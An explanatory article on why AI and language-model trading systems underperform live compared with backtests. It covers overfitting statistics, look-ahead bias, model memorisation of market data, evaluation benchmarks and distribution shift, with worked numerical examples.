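# Why AI trading systems behave differently in live markets than in design and testing

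## How an AI trading system goes from design to live trading

An AI trading system is software that uses a model trained on data to help decide what to buy and sell in a financial market. AI trading is a form of algorithmic trading, an older and broader practice in which a computer sets the terms of an order, such as its price, size or timing. Banks, fund managers, proprietary trading firms (which trade with their own money) and private individuals use these systems to trade shares, futures, currencies and cryptocurrencies.

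Builders rarely let a new system trade real money straight away. They first run a backtest, which simulates how the system would have traded on past data. Next usually comes paper trading, in which the system trades on new market data as they arrive, but with simulated money. Live trading, with real money and real orders, comes last, and the system may then behave quite differently. The design-to-live gap is the difference between the behaviour the builders intended and tested and the system's behaviour in live trading, and it can arise at almost any step.

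### One system, step by step

In *Can AI Make Money in Crypto?*, Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) backtested 32 trading methods on data from the cryptocurrency exchange OKX, moved the better ones to paper trading and reported live results for four. One of the four is simple enough to follow from start to finish. It uses XGBoost, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees into one prediction.

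The research team did all the work itself. In a firm, a modeller builds and trains the model, a trader or portfolio manager owns the strategy and runs it, a risk manager limits what it can lose, and a compliance officer checks it against market rules. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) calls for this kind of separation of tasks so that a firm depends less on any single person or unit. The regulation governs firms that trade by algorithm, and the UK carried it into its own law.

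The modeller starts with historical data. For the XGBoost system, the team used opening, high, low and closing prices and trading volumes for ten large cryptocurrencies. From these it computed 52 summary numbers, or factors, which were the model's only inputs. Historical data is cleaner than a live feed, where prices can arrive late or not at all and a vendor may later correct a figure the model has already acted on. Historical data may also contain information that nobody had at the time, which produces look-ahead bias.

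The team then trained the model on data from 2021 to 2023 to forecast a coin's return over a fixed horizon from its current factors. It used data from 2024 to choose among settings, including position limits, leverage, trading windows and the model's internal settings, and froze the configuration that performed best. The danger at this stage is overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in past data that do not recur.

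The trained model produces a signal for each of the ten coins, consisting of a predicted return and a rank among the ten. The strategy then turns these signals into positions. Here the rule was to buy the coins with the highest predicted returns and never to bet on a fall. The trader normally decides how much money to put into each coin and when to get out, within the risk manager's limits. These decisions matter because a model that trades at three times the tested size is in effect a different system.

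For the backtest, the modeller runs the model and strategy together on data not used for training or selection, in this case the year 2025. Yu and colleagues charged the simulated trades the exchange's 0.10% fee, but a backtest still relies on the assumption that each order would have found a counterparty at the recorded price. Paper trading removes part of that assumption. The trader can watch orders reach the exchange's practice environment in real time, without knowing future prices, but a simulated order still doesn't buy anything from a real seller.

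A trading system needs approval before it moves from paper trading to real money. Yu and colleagues used a mechanical rule, approving the methods that had beaten the market by the most in paper trading, after adjusting for their exposure to it. The European Commission requires regulated firms to set out their development and testing methods before they deploy or substantially update an algorithm, and to run certain tests in an environment separate from the one that trades. At this stage, the risk manager considers whether the losses seen in testing are tolerable, and the compliance officer considers whether the strategy could break market rules. The separate environment protects the market from half-tested code, but it also means that the system that passed the tests and the one that trades are two installations, whose data, settings or software versions can differ.

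Then the trader switches the system on. Each order passes through automatic pre-trade controls and goes to the exchange. The XGBoost system took about 14 seconds to go from decision to execution. Larger firms often use a second program to execute the orders. The European Commission distinguishes investment decision algorithms, which determine what to buy or sell, from order execution algorithms, which carry out the order. The modeller may know little about how the execution algorithm works, and the price can move while it runs.

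The results of the XGBoost system at each stage were as follows.

| Period | Backtest | Paper trading | Live trading | Holding Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of 2025 | 41.93% | – | – | −7.63% |
| 4 June to 21 September 2026 | 33.95% | 27.53% | – | 30.35% |
| 24 August to 21 September 2026 | −3.60% | 0.34% | −0.79% | 11.63% |

In the bottom row, the results from the three ways of running the system are within about four percentage points of each other. In the backtest column, the same frozen model beats Bitcoin by 50 points over a year but trails it by 15 points over four weeks. For this system, the switch to real orders therefore seems to have mattered much less than the change of period. Other methods showed a different pattern. For one that asks the language model Qwen what to trade, backtest and paper trading results differed by 26 points over the same summer.

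Monitoring is the last step and has no end date. The trader and the risk manager compare positions, losses and data feeds with what the tests led them to expect, because the market and the software around the model keep changing after approval. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the UK's financial regulators, published a survey of AI in finance in October 2026. Only around half of the firms that answered in full reported ongoing monitoring, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). That figure covers all types of AI, of which trading models are a small part.

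### The main kinds of system

The XGBoost system predicts returns, and human-written rules handle the rest. Of the 32 methods that Yu and colleagues tested, 24 worked this way. This makes it easier to find the fault when something goes wrong, because people can check the forecast and the position separately.

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, here a measure of trading success. The result is a policy that goes directly from the state of the market to a position. Two of the tested methods, MacroHFT and EarnHFT, received the same 52 factors as the XGBoost system, but they traded one preset coin and adjusted the holding without first making a forecast. If such a policy buys too much, there is no predicted return to inspect, because the program learned directly how much to buy.

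An LLM trading agent is a program that prompts a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, for trading decisions and carries them out through software tools. The prompt can include news and other text as well as prices. Designs differ in how much they leave to the model. In the versions that used DeepSeek and Qwen, the model chose the coin, whether to buy, sell or hold, the amount, and the prices at which to take a profit or cut a loss. FinMem, which adds a memory of earlier events, allowed only a full bet on a rise, a full bet on a fall, or no change. TradingAgents, in which several model-driven agents work on a decision together, capped each position at 15% of the account.

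Language models can also give different answers to the same question. To control for this, Yu and colleagues ran every backtest of these methods three times and averaged the results. Live results can't be averaged this way, because the system trades on whichever answer the model gives at the time.

### Who acts on the signal, and how many firms use AI

Any of these systems can trade unattended or advise a person. An unattended system sends its own orders, so people influence it by setting limits beforehand or stopping it afterwards. A person who acts on a system's signals can catch a bad recommendation, but can also spoil a good one by ignoring it, resizing it or acting late. These decisions make the account's results differ from the model's, which are the only results a backtest describes.

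Trading can legally count as algorithmic in the EU even if a human intervenes before the order goes out, since an algorithm may already have determined the order's parameters. The law firm CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* describes this guidance, which the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) issued in February 2026. ESMA now regards professional trading without computer algorithms as the exception.

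Most uses of AI in finance are far removed from placing orders. DIGIT reported that 86% of the 196 firms in the UK survey used AI of some kind. Of the 105 that completed the full questionnaire, 80% had deployed AI agents, but only 2% had agents with broad autonomy. No more than 9% expected to use agents for sensitive tasks such as executing trades, even counting plans for the coming year. These results describe only the firms that took part, not the whole sector, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The 9% figure also covers only agents, so it could leave out firms whose orders come from a conventional return-predicting model.

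ESMA's *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) lists 836 uses of AI, about half of them still in development, at more than 700 firms surveyed in the EU in the third quarter of 2025. Ten were in algorithmic trading and three in high-frequency trading, its fastest form. Trading uses were much more common among firms whose main business is trading. In the Dutch regulator AFM's *AI in the Dutch asset management sector* (2026), 26 of 36 proprietary trading firms used AI in the first half of 2025 or planned to within a year. Of those 26, 65% used it to tune the parameters of trading algorithms and 62% to predict prices.

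The most likely explanation for the difference is that the surveys reached different kinds of firms. Portugal and Malta supplied over 40% of the responses to ESMA's survey, while the Netherlands supplied eight responses, and a third of all respondents had ten employees or fewer. AI in trading appears to be rare across the financial sector but common among trading specialists. None of the three surveys measures the share of trading volume that results from AI decisions, which could be large even if few firms use AI.

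### Five measures of performance

Volatility is the standard deviation of returns, usually stated per year. Beta is a strategy's exposure to the market. A strategy with a beta of 0.5 tends to gain 0.5% when the market gains 1%.

| Measure | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sharpe ratio | Average return above the risk-free rate, divided by volatility | A strategy earns 12% a year with volatility of 16%, and cash earns 4%: (12 − 4) / 16 = 0.5 |
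| Alpha | Return beyond what exposure to the overall market explains | Cash earns 2%, the market 10%, and beta is 0.5, so exposure explains 2 + 0.5 × (10 − 2) = 6%. A strategy that earned 9% has an alpha of 3 points |
| Drawdown | Fall in an account's value from a peak to a later low | An account grows from $100,000 to $120,000 and sinks to $90,000: 30,000 / 120,000 = 25% |
| Slippage | Difference between the price at the decision and the price of the fill | The system decides to buy at $50.00 and pays $50.05: 0.1%, or 10 basis points (hundredths of one per cent) |
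| Leverage | Size of a position relative to the capital behind it | $10,000 supports a position of $50,000, a leverage of 5. A 4% fall in price costs $2,000, a fifth of the capital |

Any one of these measures can mislead when read alone. The XGBoost system gained 42% in the 2025 backtest with a Sharpe ratio of 1.08, which looks comfortable, but its maximum drawdown was also 42%. In the same backtest, Yu and colleagues recorded an alpha of 278% for the DeepSeek method, the highest of all, even though its account lost 43% over the year and at one point stood 97% below its peak. This can happen because alpha is based on average returns, and a leveraged account can have a positive average return while it shrinks. For example, a gain of 100% followed by a loss of 60% averages out at plus 20% but turns $100 into $80.

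### Three things called instability

Traders who call a system unstable may mean that its returns are lower than in testing, that its risk is higher than designed, or that its decisions change without good reason. A system with excess risk takes larger positions or has deeper drawdowns than anyone approved. This can happen while the system is making money, and in a rising market the extra gains from accidentally doubled leverage can be mistaken for skill. A system whose decisions change without good reason might buy in the morning and sell in the afternoon on identical data, but with luck it can still earn roughly the backtested return for a while.

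The live run of the XGBoost system shows that a system can have clearly disappointing returns without taking more risk than expected. It lost 0.79% while Bitcoin gained almost 12%. Its maximum drawdown was 9.0%, compared with 10.2% in a backtest of the same four weeks, so by that measure it took no more risk than the simulation implied. Whether its decisions were consistent cannot be determined from its returns.

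One losing month is very weak evidence that the returns have fallen short of the design. Suppose the backtested annual Sharpe ratio of 1.08 was genuine. Sharpe ratios scale with the square root of time, so the monthly figure is 1.08 / √12, or about 0.31. If monthly returns follow a bell curve, such a system earns less than the risk-free rate in about 38% of months, compared with 50% for a worthless system with a Sharpe ratio of zero. A bad month is therefore only about 1.3 times as likely from the worthless system as from the good one. Telling the two apart at the usual standard of two standard errors takes roughly (2 / 1.08)² years, or nearly three and a half, if the market stays the same throughout.

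Excess risk and erratic decisions show up much sooner if someone checks for them. The account shows positions and leverage every day, and a few weeks of daily returns give a fair estimate of volatility. The modeller can check for erratic decisions immediately by feeding the system yesterday's inputs again and comparing the orders.

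## Why tests on past data overstate a model's performance

It takes years of live results to separate luck from skill, so builders rely mostly on backtests, which can simulate a decade of trading in minutes. That speed lets them test thousands of strategies, and the best result will look good even if none of the strategies has any merit. Backtests can also suffer from look-ahead bias, the use of information that wasn't available at the time of the simulated trade. A language model can introduce this bias by remembering later events from its training data. Selecting the best result and look-ahead bias both inflate simulated profits, and a reader can't detect either from a chart of those profits.

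### The best of many worthless strategies

Suppose a modeller tries 100 versions of a strategy on four years of data, and none of them can predict returns. Every true Sharpe ratio is zero, but the measured ratios scatter around zero with a standard error of about 1/√y for y years of data, or 0.5 here. Two or three versions will typically show a Sharpe ratio above 1 by luck, and the modeller will keep the best.

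Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, gave an approximation for how high the best one will be on average:

expected best Sharpe ratio ≈ (1/√y) × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here N is the number of independent trials, Φ⁻¹(p) is the value with a share p of the area under a standard bell curve to its left, γ is the Euler–Mascheroni constant (about 0.577) and e is about 2.718. With N = 100, the two Φ⁻¹ values are 2.33 and 2.68, and the bracket is 0.423 × 2.33 + 0.577 × 2.68 = 2.53. Dividing by √4 gives 1.27.

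A Sharpe ratio of 1.27 over four years is 2.5 standard errors above zero, so anyone who tested only the winning method would call it significant. The best Sharpe ratio expected from a set of worthless methods falls with more data and rises slowly with more trials. It is 1.57 for ten trials on one year of data, and 1 for 45 independent trials on five years. By the same formula, the best of 32 worthless methods over one year would average about 2.1, so the XGBoost system's 1.08, from a test of 32 methods, is weaker evidence of skill than it appears.

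Bailey and colleagues also generated about four years of random daily prices and searched for the best monthly trading rule, varying the entry day, the holding period, the loss at which to exit and the direction of the bet. On this one series, the best of 8,800 combinations had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, which happens to match the formula's result for 100 independent trials. For 8,800 independent trials, the formula would give about 1.9. The search probably fell short of that because the combinations overlap. For example, buying on the eleventh business day and holding for four days earns nearly the same as holding for five.

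Records of real strategies also show large gaps between backtests and later results. Quantopian was a website where members wrote and backtested trading algorithms. *All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) compared the backtests of 888 of these algorithms with their performance on at least six months of later data. The backtested Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later results. The shortfall was also larger for algorithms that members had backtested more often, as would be expected if selection caused it.

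That relationship is weak partly because of noise. Over six months, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, even a perfect measure of skill would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The 2.5% figure is still low enough to suggest that the backtests were poor guides.

Investment banks sell clients rule-based strategies under the name "alternative beta". Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez (2017) studied 215 of these strategies and found that the median Sharpe ratio fell by 73% from the backtest to the live period, according to Alpha Architect's *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (2018). The fall was over 30 percentage points greater for the most complex strategies than for the simplest. Changing markets could account for part of the overall decline,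 but the link with complexity suggests overfitting, because a complex strategy has more settings that can be fitted to past data.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

An analyst who knows the number of trials can allow for it. *The Deflated Sharpe Ratio* (Bailey and López de Prado, 2014) proposed a statistic that corrects for selection and for returns that don't follow a bell curve. The calculation, which uses Sharpe ratios per period (usually per day), is as follows.

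1. Work out the hurdle SR₀, the Sharpe ratio that the best of N worthless trials would reach by luck. This is the bracket in the formula above multiplied by √V, where V is the variance of the Sharpe ratios across the trials.
2. Subtract the hurdle from the measured Sharpe ratio SR and divide by its standard error, √[(1 − γ₃ × SR + (γ₄ − 1)/4 × SR²) / (T − 1)]. Here T is the number of returns, γ₃ their skewness and γ₄ their kurtosis, a measure of how common extreme returns are. A strategy with many small gains and a few large losses has negative skewness, which makes the standard error larger.
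3. Look up the result on the bell curve to turn it into a probability.

For example, a strategy might have a measured annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5 over 1,000 trading days, with returns that follow a bell curve and V equal to what it would be if every trial were worthless.

| Independent trials | Hurdle (annual Sharpe ratio) | Deflated Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.79 | 92% |
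| 100 | 1.27 | 68% |
| 1,000 | 1.63 | 40% |

The four rows show the same backtest and differ only in how many other attempts the modeller discarded. An investor who receives only the winning attempt's returns cannot work out that number.

The 68% in the table means that a strategy whose true Sharpe ratio was exactly 1.27 would score below 1.5 in 68% of such samples. It is easy to misread as a 68% chance that the strategy works. *How to Use the Sharpe Ratio*, by López de Prado, Lipton and Zoonekynd, lists mistaking test results for the probability that an investment is truly effective as one of five common errors. *Systematic Asset Allocation using Flexible Views for South African Markets* (2019) makes this error when it interprets a deflated Sharpe ratio as a 40% chance that the strategy's true Sharpe ratio is above zero.

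N is the hardest input to supply because the formula assumes independent trials, while most of a modeller's attempts are variations on each other. Counting them all sets the threshold too high. One remedy is to group trials with similar returns and count the groups, as in the South African study. *Equity Strategy Backtesting* (2026) also bases its robustness grade on an effective number of independent trials rather than on all settings tried.

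It is also hard to decide what counts as a trial. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, give the example of a researcher who combines four prompts with three memory settings and runs each of the 12 combinations five times, for 60 runs in total. The researcher chooses among 12 candidates when picking the combination with the best average, but among 60 when picking the single best run.

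People don't reliably remember how many strategies they tried, and automated search makes this worse. *What survives honest evaluation?* (2026) describes a system in which language models propose and refine strategies, and a ledger automatically records every distinct strategy evaluation. N and V then come from the ledger rather than the author's estimate.

Counting every trial can set a high hurdle for a strategy's Sharpe ratio. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (2026) had recorded 545 trials by the time it evaluated its planned strategies on 139 days of data. That put the hurdle at 0.26 per day, or about 4 per year, far above what any of the strategies achieved. The hurdle is probably too strict, because it treats all 545 trials as independent and because most of them measured something other than a Sharpe ratio. But even ten independent trials would put the hurdle at about 2 per year with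 139 days of data.

### The probability of backtest overfitting

Researchers can also judge a selection without estimating how many of the trials were independent. *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (Bailey, Borwein and colleagues, 2014) presents a procedure for estimating how often the strategy that performs best on one part of the data performs worse than the median candidate on the rest.

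1. Put the returns of every trial into one table, with a row for each day and a column for each trial.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of blocks, for example 16, keeping the days within each block together.
3. Use half of the blocks for selection and the other half for checking. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each of these splits, find the trial with the best Sharpe ratio in the selection half and note its rank in the checking half.
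5. Count the splits in which the winner ranked below the median. Their share is the probability of backtest overfitting.

For the 8,800 trading rules tested on random prices, the procedure gave a 55% probability of overfitting, so picking the best rule was about as useful as picking one at random. Bailey and colleagues then added a real effect to the data by raising average returns in the first five days of each month. The best rule's Sharpe ratio rose only from 1.27 to 1.54, which would hardly have been enough to distinguish the real effect from a spurious one, but the probability of overfitting fell to 13%.

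The method requires the daily returns of every trial, including the failures. If a modeller deletes the failures, the winner is no longer ranked against everything tried, and the estimate of overfitting comes out too low. Adding hopeless strategies to the table of returns also lowers the estimate, because the winner easily beats them. When an algorithm searches for good settings step by step, the table should include only the returns from the final settings of each search.

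The probability of backtest overfitting can be high even when all the candidate strategies are good. If they perform almost equally well, the best one in one half of the data will often rank below the median in the other. A modeller can also overfit to this measure by repeatedly adjusting a strategy until the probability looks low.

Neither statistic corrects errors in the simulation. If the backtest leaves out trading costs or trades on news before it was published, both will assess the wrong returns. A strategy can pass every such correction and still have a materially different Sharpe ratio in another backtesting program, according to *Implementation Risk in Portfolio Backtesting* (2026).

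### Information from after the simulated date

Look-ahead bias often comes from databases that store the date of a news item but not the time. Suppose a company publishes good results at 16:05 New York time, five minutes after the stock market closes. Such a database will match the headline with that day's closing price, and the backtest will buy at the 16:00 price using news from 16:05.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) measured how much results improve when a test trades on headlines before they were published. The test used a simple rule with no AI: buy for a day after a headline about strong earnings or a raised outlook, and bet on a fall after the opposite. On data from 2026, the rule earned 32.0 basis points per trade when headlines were matched to prices by date and trades ran from close to close. It lost 6.7 basis points per trade when each headline was available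 only from its publication time and trades started at the next market opening. Nearly all of the difference came from 178 headlines published after the close. Trades on these headlines earned 103.0 basis points each when matched by date, but lost 8.3 when publication times were used.

The choice of assets can also leak information about the future into a test. Wang's benchmark covers 56 of today's largest US companies. Holding them in equal amounts through 2020 would have earned 40.1%, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500, mainly because the companies were chosen for their size in 2026, which nobody could have known in January 2020. Xu and colleagues found a subtler case in FinCon, a trading system built from several language-model agents. Its designers included a stock only if it had more than 800 news articles over the training and testing periods combined, so a stock's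 eligibility depended partly on how much news coverage it would get during the testing period.

### What language models remember

Careful dating keeps future information out of a conventional model, because such a model learns only from its training data. The XGBoost system trained on data from 2021 to 2023 contained no information about 2025. But a language model's training text includes years of market reports up to a cutoff date, so in a backtest on a year before the cutoff, its parameters may already contain information about what happened next. Filtering the inputs does not remove that information.

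To test how much a model had memorized, Wang asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna how individual stocks had moved over particular 20-day windows in 2022, without giving it any data. The rank correlation between its answers and the actual moves was 0.69, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is no better than chance. Its answers had the right direction 75% of the time, compared with 53% for always choosing the more common direction. For windows after its training cutoff, the correlation was 0.25, with a 95% interval that included zero. The risk to a backtest depends on the model. On the 2022 windows, the correlation was 0.52 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, 0.24 for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and 0.06 for Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model from Meta.

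Telling a model to ignore information from after a given date doesn't reliably work. In *The Memorization Problem* (2025), Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models could recall economic and financial data and kept using it even when told to respect a historical cutoff date.

It is harder to establish how much this memory adds to trading returns. *Profit Mirage* (2025) reports that the backtested returns of language-model agents disappear once the test period moves past the models' training cutoff. Agents trading on memory would show this pattern. However, Xu and colleagues point out that market conditions also differ in a later period, so a decline after the cutoff cannot by itself prove that memory was the cause.

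Earlier studies tested language models on a few stocks over a few months. FINSABER (2025), a backtesting framework, extended the tests to two decades and more than 100 stocks and funds, and the advantages those studies had reported for language models shrank considerably. Wang objects that the models had been trained on text about most of those years, but this should, if anything, have improved their results. Short periods and hand-picked stocks more likely explain the original successes.

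Wang avoided the problem of changing markets by comparing runs over the same period. Each model traded a period twice, once with real names and dates and once "blind", with aliases for the companies, day numbers for the dates and rescaled prices. In 43 pairs of runs, those with real names earned 1.3 percentage points more on average. They also had a higher beta in 38 of the 43 pairs, by 0.21 on average, which means that the agents mostly just held more stock when they saw real names. Real names also didn't improve GPT-5.6 Luna's forecasts, even though it remembered 2022 well. There is good evidence that at least some models remember the test period, but the agents in this experiment made little use of that memory. Agents with a different prompt might use it more, and these agents may still have used some of it in the blind runs.

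### A backtest with the future removed

Wang built these precautions into a benchmark called rta-bench-1, released in November 2026. It replays three periods of the US stock market: the rise from January to November 2026, the long fall of 2022, and the crash and recovery of 2020. An agent sees only headlines published before the market closes, decides after every fifth close, and trades at the next day's opening price, with trading costs included. Six models completed 91 runs.

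None of the runs had a statistically significant alpha after adjustment for exposure to the market, company size, growth stocks and momentum (the tendency of recent winners to keep winning). This is weak evidence about any single run, because the standard error of its alpha was about 7 percentage points a year, so only an alpha of roughly 14 points would have been significant. The average alpha over all runs is more informative. It was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, so any average edge was probably too small to be useful. In the median run, 78% of the return came from exposures that an investor could have bought cheaply through index funds.

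Wang also replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day. The agents' real decisions ranked on average at the 54th percentile of these random alternatives, compared with the 50th expected from agents with no skill. Removing all the headlines changed the agents' returns by −0.3 percentage points, with an interval from −3.4 to 2.7.

The largest of the six were mid-size commercial models, so the most capable models of late 2026 might do better. The comparison also shows that a single backtest is a poor way to rank models. Two runs that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 points apart on average, while the best and worst models of 2026 were 8.7 points apart.

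Benchmarks designed to hide future data from an agent need to be tested for leaks. Wang replaced all prices and headlines after a chosen day with random ones and checked whether anything the agent had seen up to that day changed, which would reveal a leak. To test this check, Wang planted 48 leaks, including headlines matched by date and timestamps four hours early. The check missed 12 of them when it used days at fixed points in each period, because the agent did not trade on any of those days in the 2026 runs. It caught all 48 after Wang moved the check days to trading days. The check covers only what enters the prompt, so it cannot detect what the model remembers from training.

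### How often researchers take precautions

Published research on language-model trading rarely documents these safeguards. Xu and colleagues examined 18 studies from 2022 to 2026, including FinMem and TradingAgents, and judged each on six points: the timing of information, the model's memory, the choice of assets, trading costs, the selection of settings together with repeated runs, and coverage of different market periods. Coverage of market periods was the only criterion that any study fully met.

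Of the 16 papers for which the model's memory mattered, 11 did not address it. None of the papers corrected for the number of trials, whether with the deflated Sharpe ratio, the probability of backtest overfitting or any other method. Readers cannot make the correction themselves, because tables of average results omit the search history and return series that the calculations require. Of ten papers with real market prices and complete dates, eight had no continuous test of a year or longer.

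A test can follow good practice and still overstate performance. FinMem used five repeated trials and a significance test, but it chose the agent's risk setting by comparing which one earned the most in the test period. Repeating the trials shows how much the agent's answers vary, but it doesn't correct for choosing the setting that did best on the test data.

Xu and colleagues picked their 18 papers by hand to cover the main designs, so the counts are not estimates for the whole field. A missing disclosure also doesn't prove that a result is wrong. A larger review, *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026), found similar gaps in disclosure across 164 papers from 2023 to 2025 on language models in finance. Each of the five biases it looked for, including look-ahead bias and the omission of failed companies, was discussed in no more than 28% of the papers.

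### What the remedies leave unsolved

The oldest remedy is to hold out part of the data, build the strategy on the rest and then test it on the held-out part. This works only if the modeller tests once. If the result disappoints and the modeller adjusts the strategy, the held-out data has become part of the search, and readers can't tell from the final figures how often this happened. Bailey and colleagues, in their work on the probability of overfitting, add that an experienced modeller already knows roughly how markets behaved in the held-out years and may design for them without meaning to. They also object to using the method on short samples, citing a recommendation against holding out data when there are fewer than 1,000 observations, which is about 20 years of data for a strategy that trades weekly.

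A language model's training data can cover any period before its cutoff, so data from before the cutoff can't serve as a held-out test. Testing only on later data solves this if the developer's stated cutoff is accurate, which outsiders can't verify. It also makes the test short: Anthropic gives June 2026 as the cutoff of Claude Haiku 5.5, which left about five months of Wang's 2026 period for testing. Each new version of a model has a later cutoff, so a firm that always uses the latest version will never have a long record of results from after its cutoff.

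Date-limited models avoid the need for a short test period. He, Lv, Manela and Wu (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, trained a series of models, each on text from before a different date, so that a backtest on a given year can use a model trained on nothing later. This depends on the text having reliable dates, and a 2015 web page edited in 2020 can introduce later information. A more practical limitation is that a firm may intend to trade with a large commercial model. A backtest of a specially trained model then gives some evidence about the strategy but little about how the commercial model would carry it out.

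Masking company names lets a firm test the model it means to use, but the model may still recognise the companies or the period from other clues. A market-wide fall of a third within 23 trading days points to early 2020 even without names, and Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu found that models were good at identifying masked companies from little context. A researcher can ask the model to identify the period, but a model that fails may still hold the information and use it under a different prompt. Masking also changes the agent's behaviour. Wang's agents took more market risk when they saw real names, which they will always see in live trading, so a masked backtest may understate the live system's risk.

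The only complete protection against look-ahead bias is to test on days that have not happened yet. Bailey and colleagues praise an example from before language models, in which Leinweber and Sisk presented a strategy at a conference and announced that they would publish its results on new data six months later. Several benchmarks now test language-model agents in a similar way with simulated money, including DeepFund and LiveTradeBench, which ran for 50 trading days. Both leave out transaction fees, so they measure how well an agent predicts the market but not what it would have earned after fees.

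Such tests are also short, and nobody can repeat them. Over 50 trading days, a measured annual Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 2.2. If 20 agents with no skill and unrelated returns entered, the best of them would finish with a Sharpe ratio of about 4.3 on average. Real agents tend to hold many of the same stocks, which lowers the figure, but much of the winner's lead in a two-month contest still comes from picking the best of many noisy results. The organisers also can't choose the market conditions, and two calm months of trading don't show what an agent would do in a crash.

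## How markets change after a model is trained

A model can pass a properly run backtest and still fail in live trading, because markets keep changing after the training data ends. For example, the XGBoost system that Yu and colleagues tested had a frozen configuration, so it could not have adapted to any market changes between its strong backtest on 2025 data and its four weeks of live trading in 2026.

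Such a change is called distribution shift, or concept drift. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026), a general survey of drift detection methods, distinguishes abrupt, gradual, incremental and recurring drift. A currency that loses its peg overnight causes abrupt drift, while the return of a calm market after a crisis is an example of recurring drift. In finance, people more often call such a shift a regime change. A regime is a period in which market relationships and volatility are roughly stable.

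### Changes in the inputs and in what they predict

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, distinguish two sources of drift. Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, as when a model trained in calm years starts to receive price swings twice as large. Concept shift is a change in the returns that follow from given inputs. For example, stocks that have recently risen may start to fall back instead of rising further. Both shifts often occur together in a crisis.

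Covariate shift can make a model less accurate even if the relation between inputs and returns stays the same. For example, a linear model may fit the middle of a curved relation well, but it will make large errors once the inputs move away from the middle.

Capponi and colleagues prove an upper limit on a model's excess error, which is its error beyond that of the best possible forecast. Leaving out constants, the limit is:

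excess error ≤ misspecification + estimation error + distance between the training data and the present

Misspecification is the error that would remain in the best model of the chosen type, such as the best straight line through a curve. Estimation error comes from limited data. The distance between the present and a period in the training data is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two, so it lies between 0 and 1.

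More data reduces only the estimation error, and a longer history may increase the distance between the training data and the market the model trades in. Capponi and colleagues also prove that no training method is guaranteed to avoid the loss this distance causes. A backtest shows how well a model performed given the distance between its training data and the test period, but the distance to next year's market remains unknown.

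### A strategy with one signal

The effect of each change is easiest to see in a strategy with a single signal that averages zero. The model has estimated a slope, which is the predicted return per unit of signal, and the strategy holds a position in proportion to the prediction:

position = estimated slope × signal

return = live slope × signal + noise

Multiplying the two gives the profit. The noise averages out, and the square of the signal averages to its variance, so:

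expected profit = estimated slope × live slope × signal variance

Suppose the estimated slope is 0.2, so that a signal of 1 predicts a return of 0.2% the next day. The strategy holds $1 million for each 1% of predicted return, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2% a day. The table shows what happens if the market changes while the model stays the same. The typical position and the daily risk are standard deviations, and the Sharpe ratio ignores interest on cash.

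| Market | Live slope | Signal variance | Typical position | Expected daily profit | Daily risk | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.2 | 1 | $200,000 | $400 | $4,000 | 1.6 |
| Slope halves | 0.1 | 1 | $200,000 | $200 | $4,000 | 0.8 |
| Slope changes sign | −0.2 | 1 | $200,000 | −$400 | $4,000 | −1.6 |
| Signal variance doubles | 0.2 | 2 | $283,000 | $800 | $5,700 | 2.2 |
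| Variance doubles and slope changes sign | −0.2 | 2 | $283,000 | −$800 | $5,700 | −2.2 |

If the slope halves, the strategy makes half the profit for the same risk, and its positions still look normal. If the slope changes sign but keeps its size, the strategy loses as much as it used to earn, and its expected losses are largest on the days when the signal is strongest.

When only the signal's variance doubles, typical positions grow by 41% even though the system's design hasn't changed. Profits grow too, so the trader may not object. But volatile signals often come with volatile returns, and if the standard deviation of the noise also doubled, daily risk would be 2.8 times what it was in training. The builder can prevent positions from growing this way by capping them or by dividing the signal by its recent standard deviation, but this gives up some profit if the larger signals were genuine.

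Live profit can fall short of training profit even if the market hasn't changed. On the training data, the strategy's average profit is the estimated slope squared times the signal variance, because the slope was fitted to those data. Live profit divided by training profit is therefore the live slope divided by the estimated slope. A ratio of one half could mean that the true slope has halved, or that it was always half the estimate. *In-Sample and Out-of-Sample Sharpe Ratios for Linear Predictive Models* (2025) derives formulas for the share of a Sharpe ratio that remains outside the training data, and finds that strategies with low true Sharpe ratios are the most prone to overfitting.

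### How much history to train on

The obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but this requires choosing how many days to use. In the example, the slope estimated from n days has a standard error of about 2/√n. With 60 days, the standard error is 0.26, which is larger than the slope. It falls to 0.13 with 250 days and 0.06 with 1,000 days.

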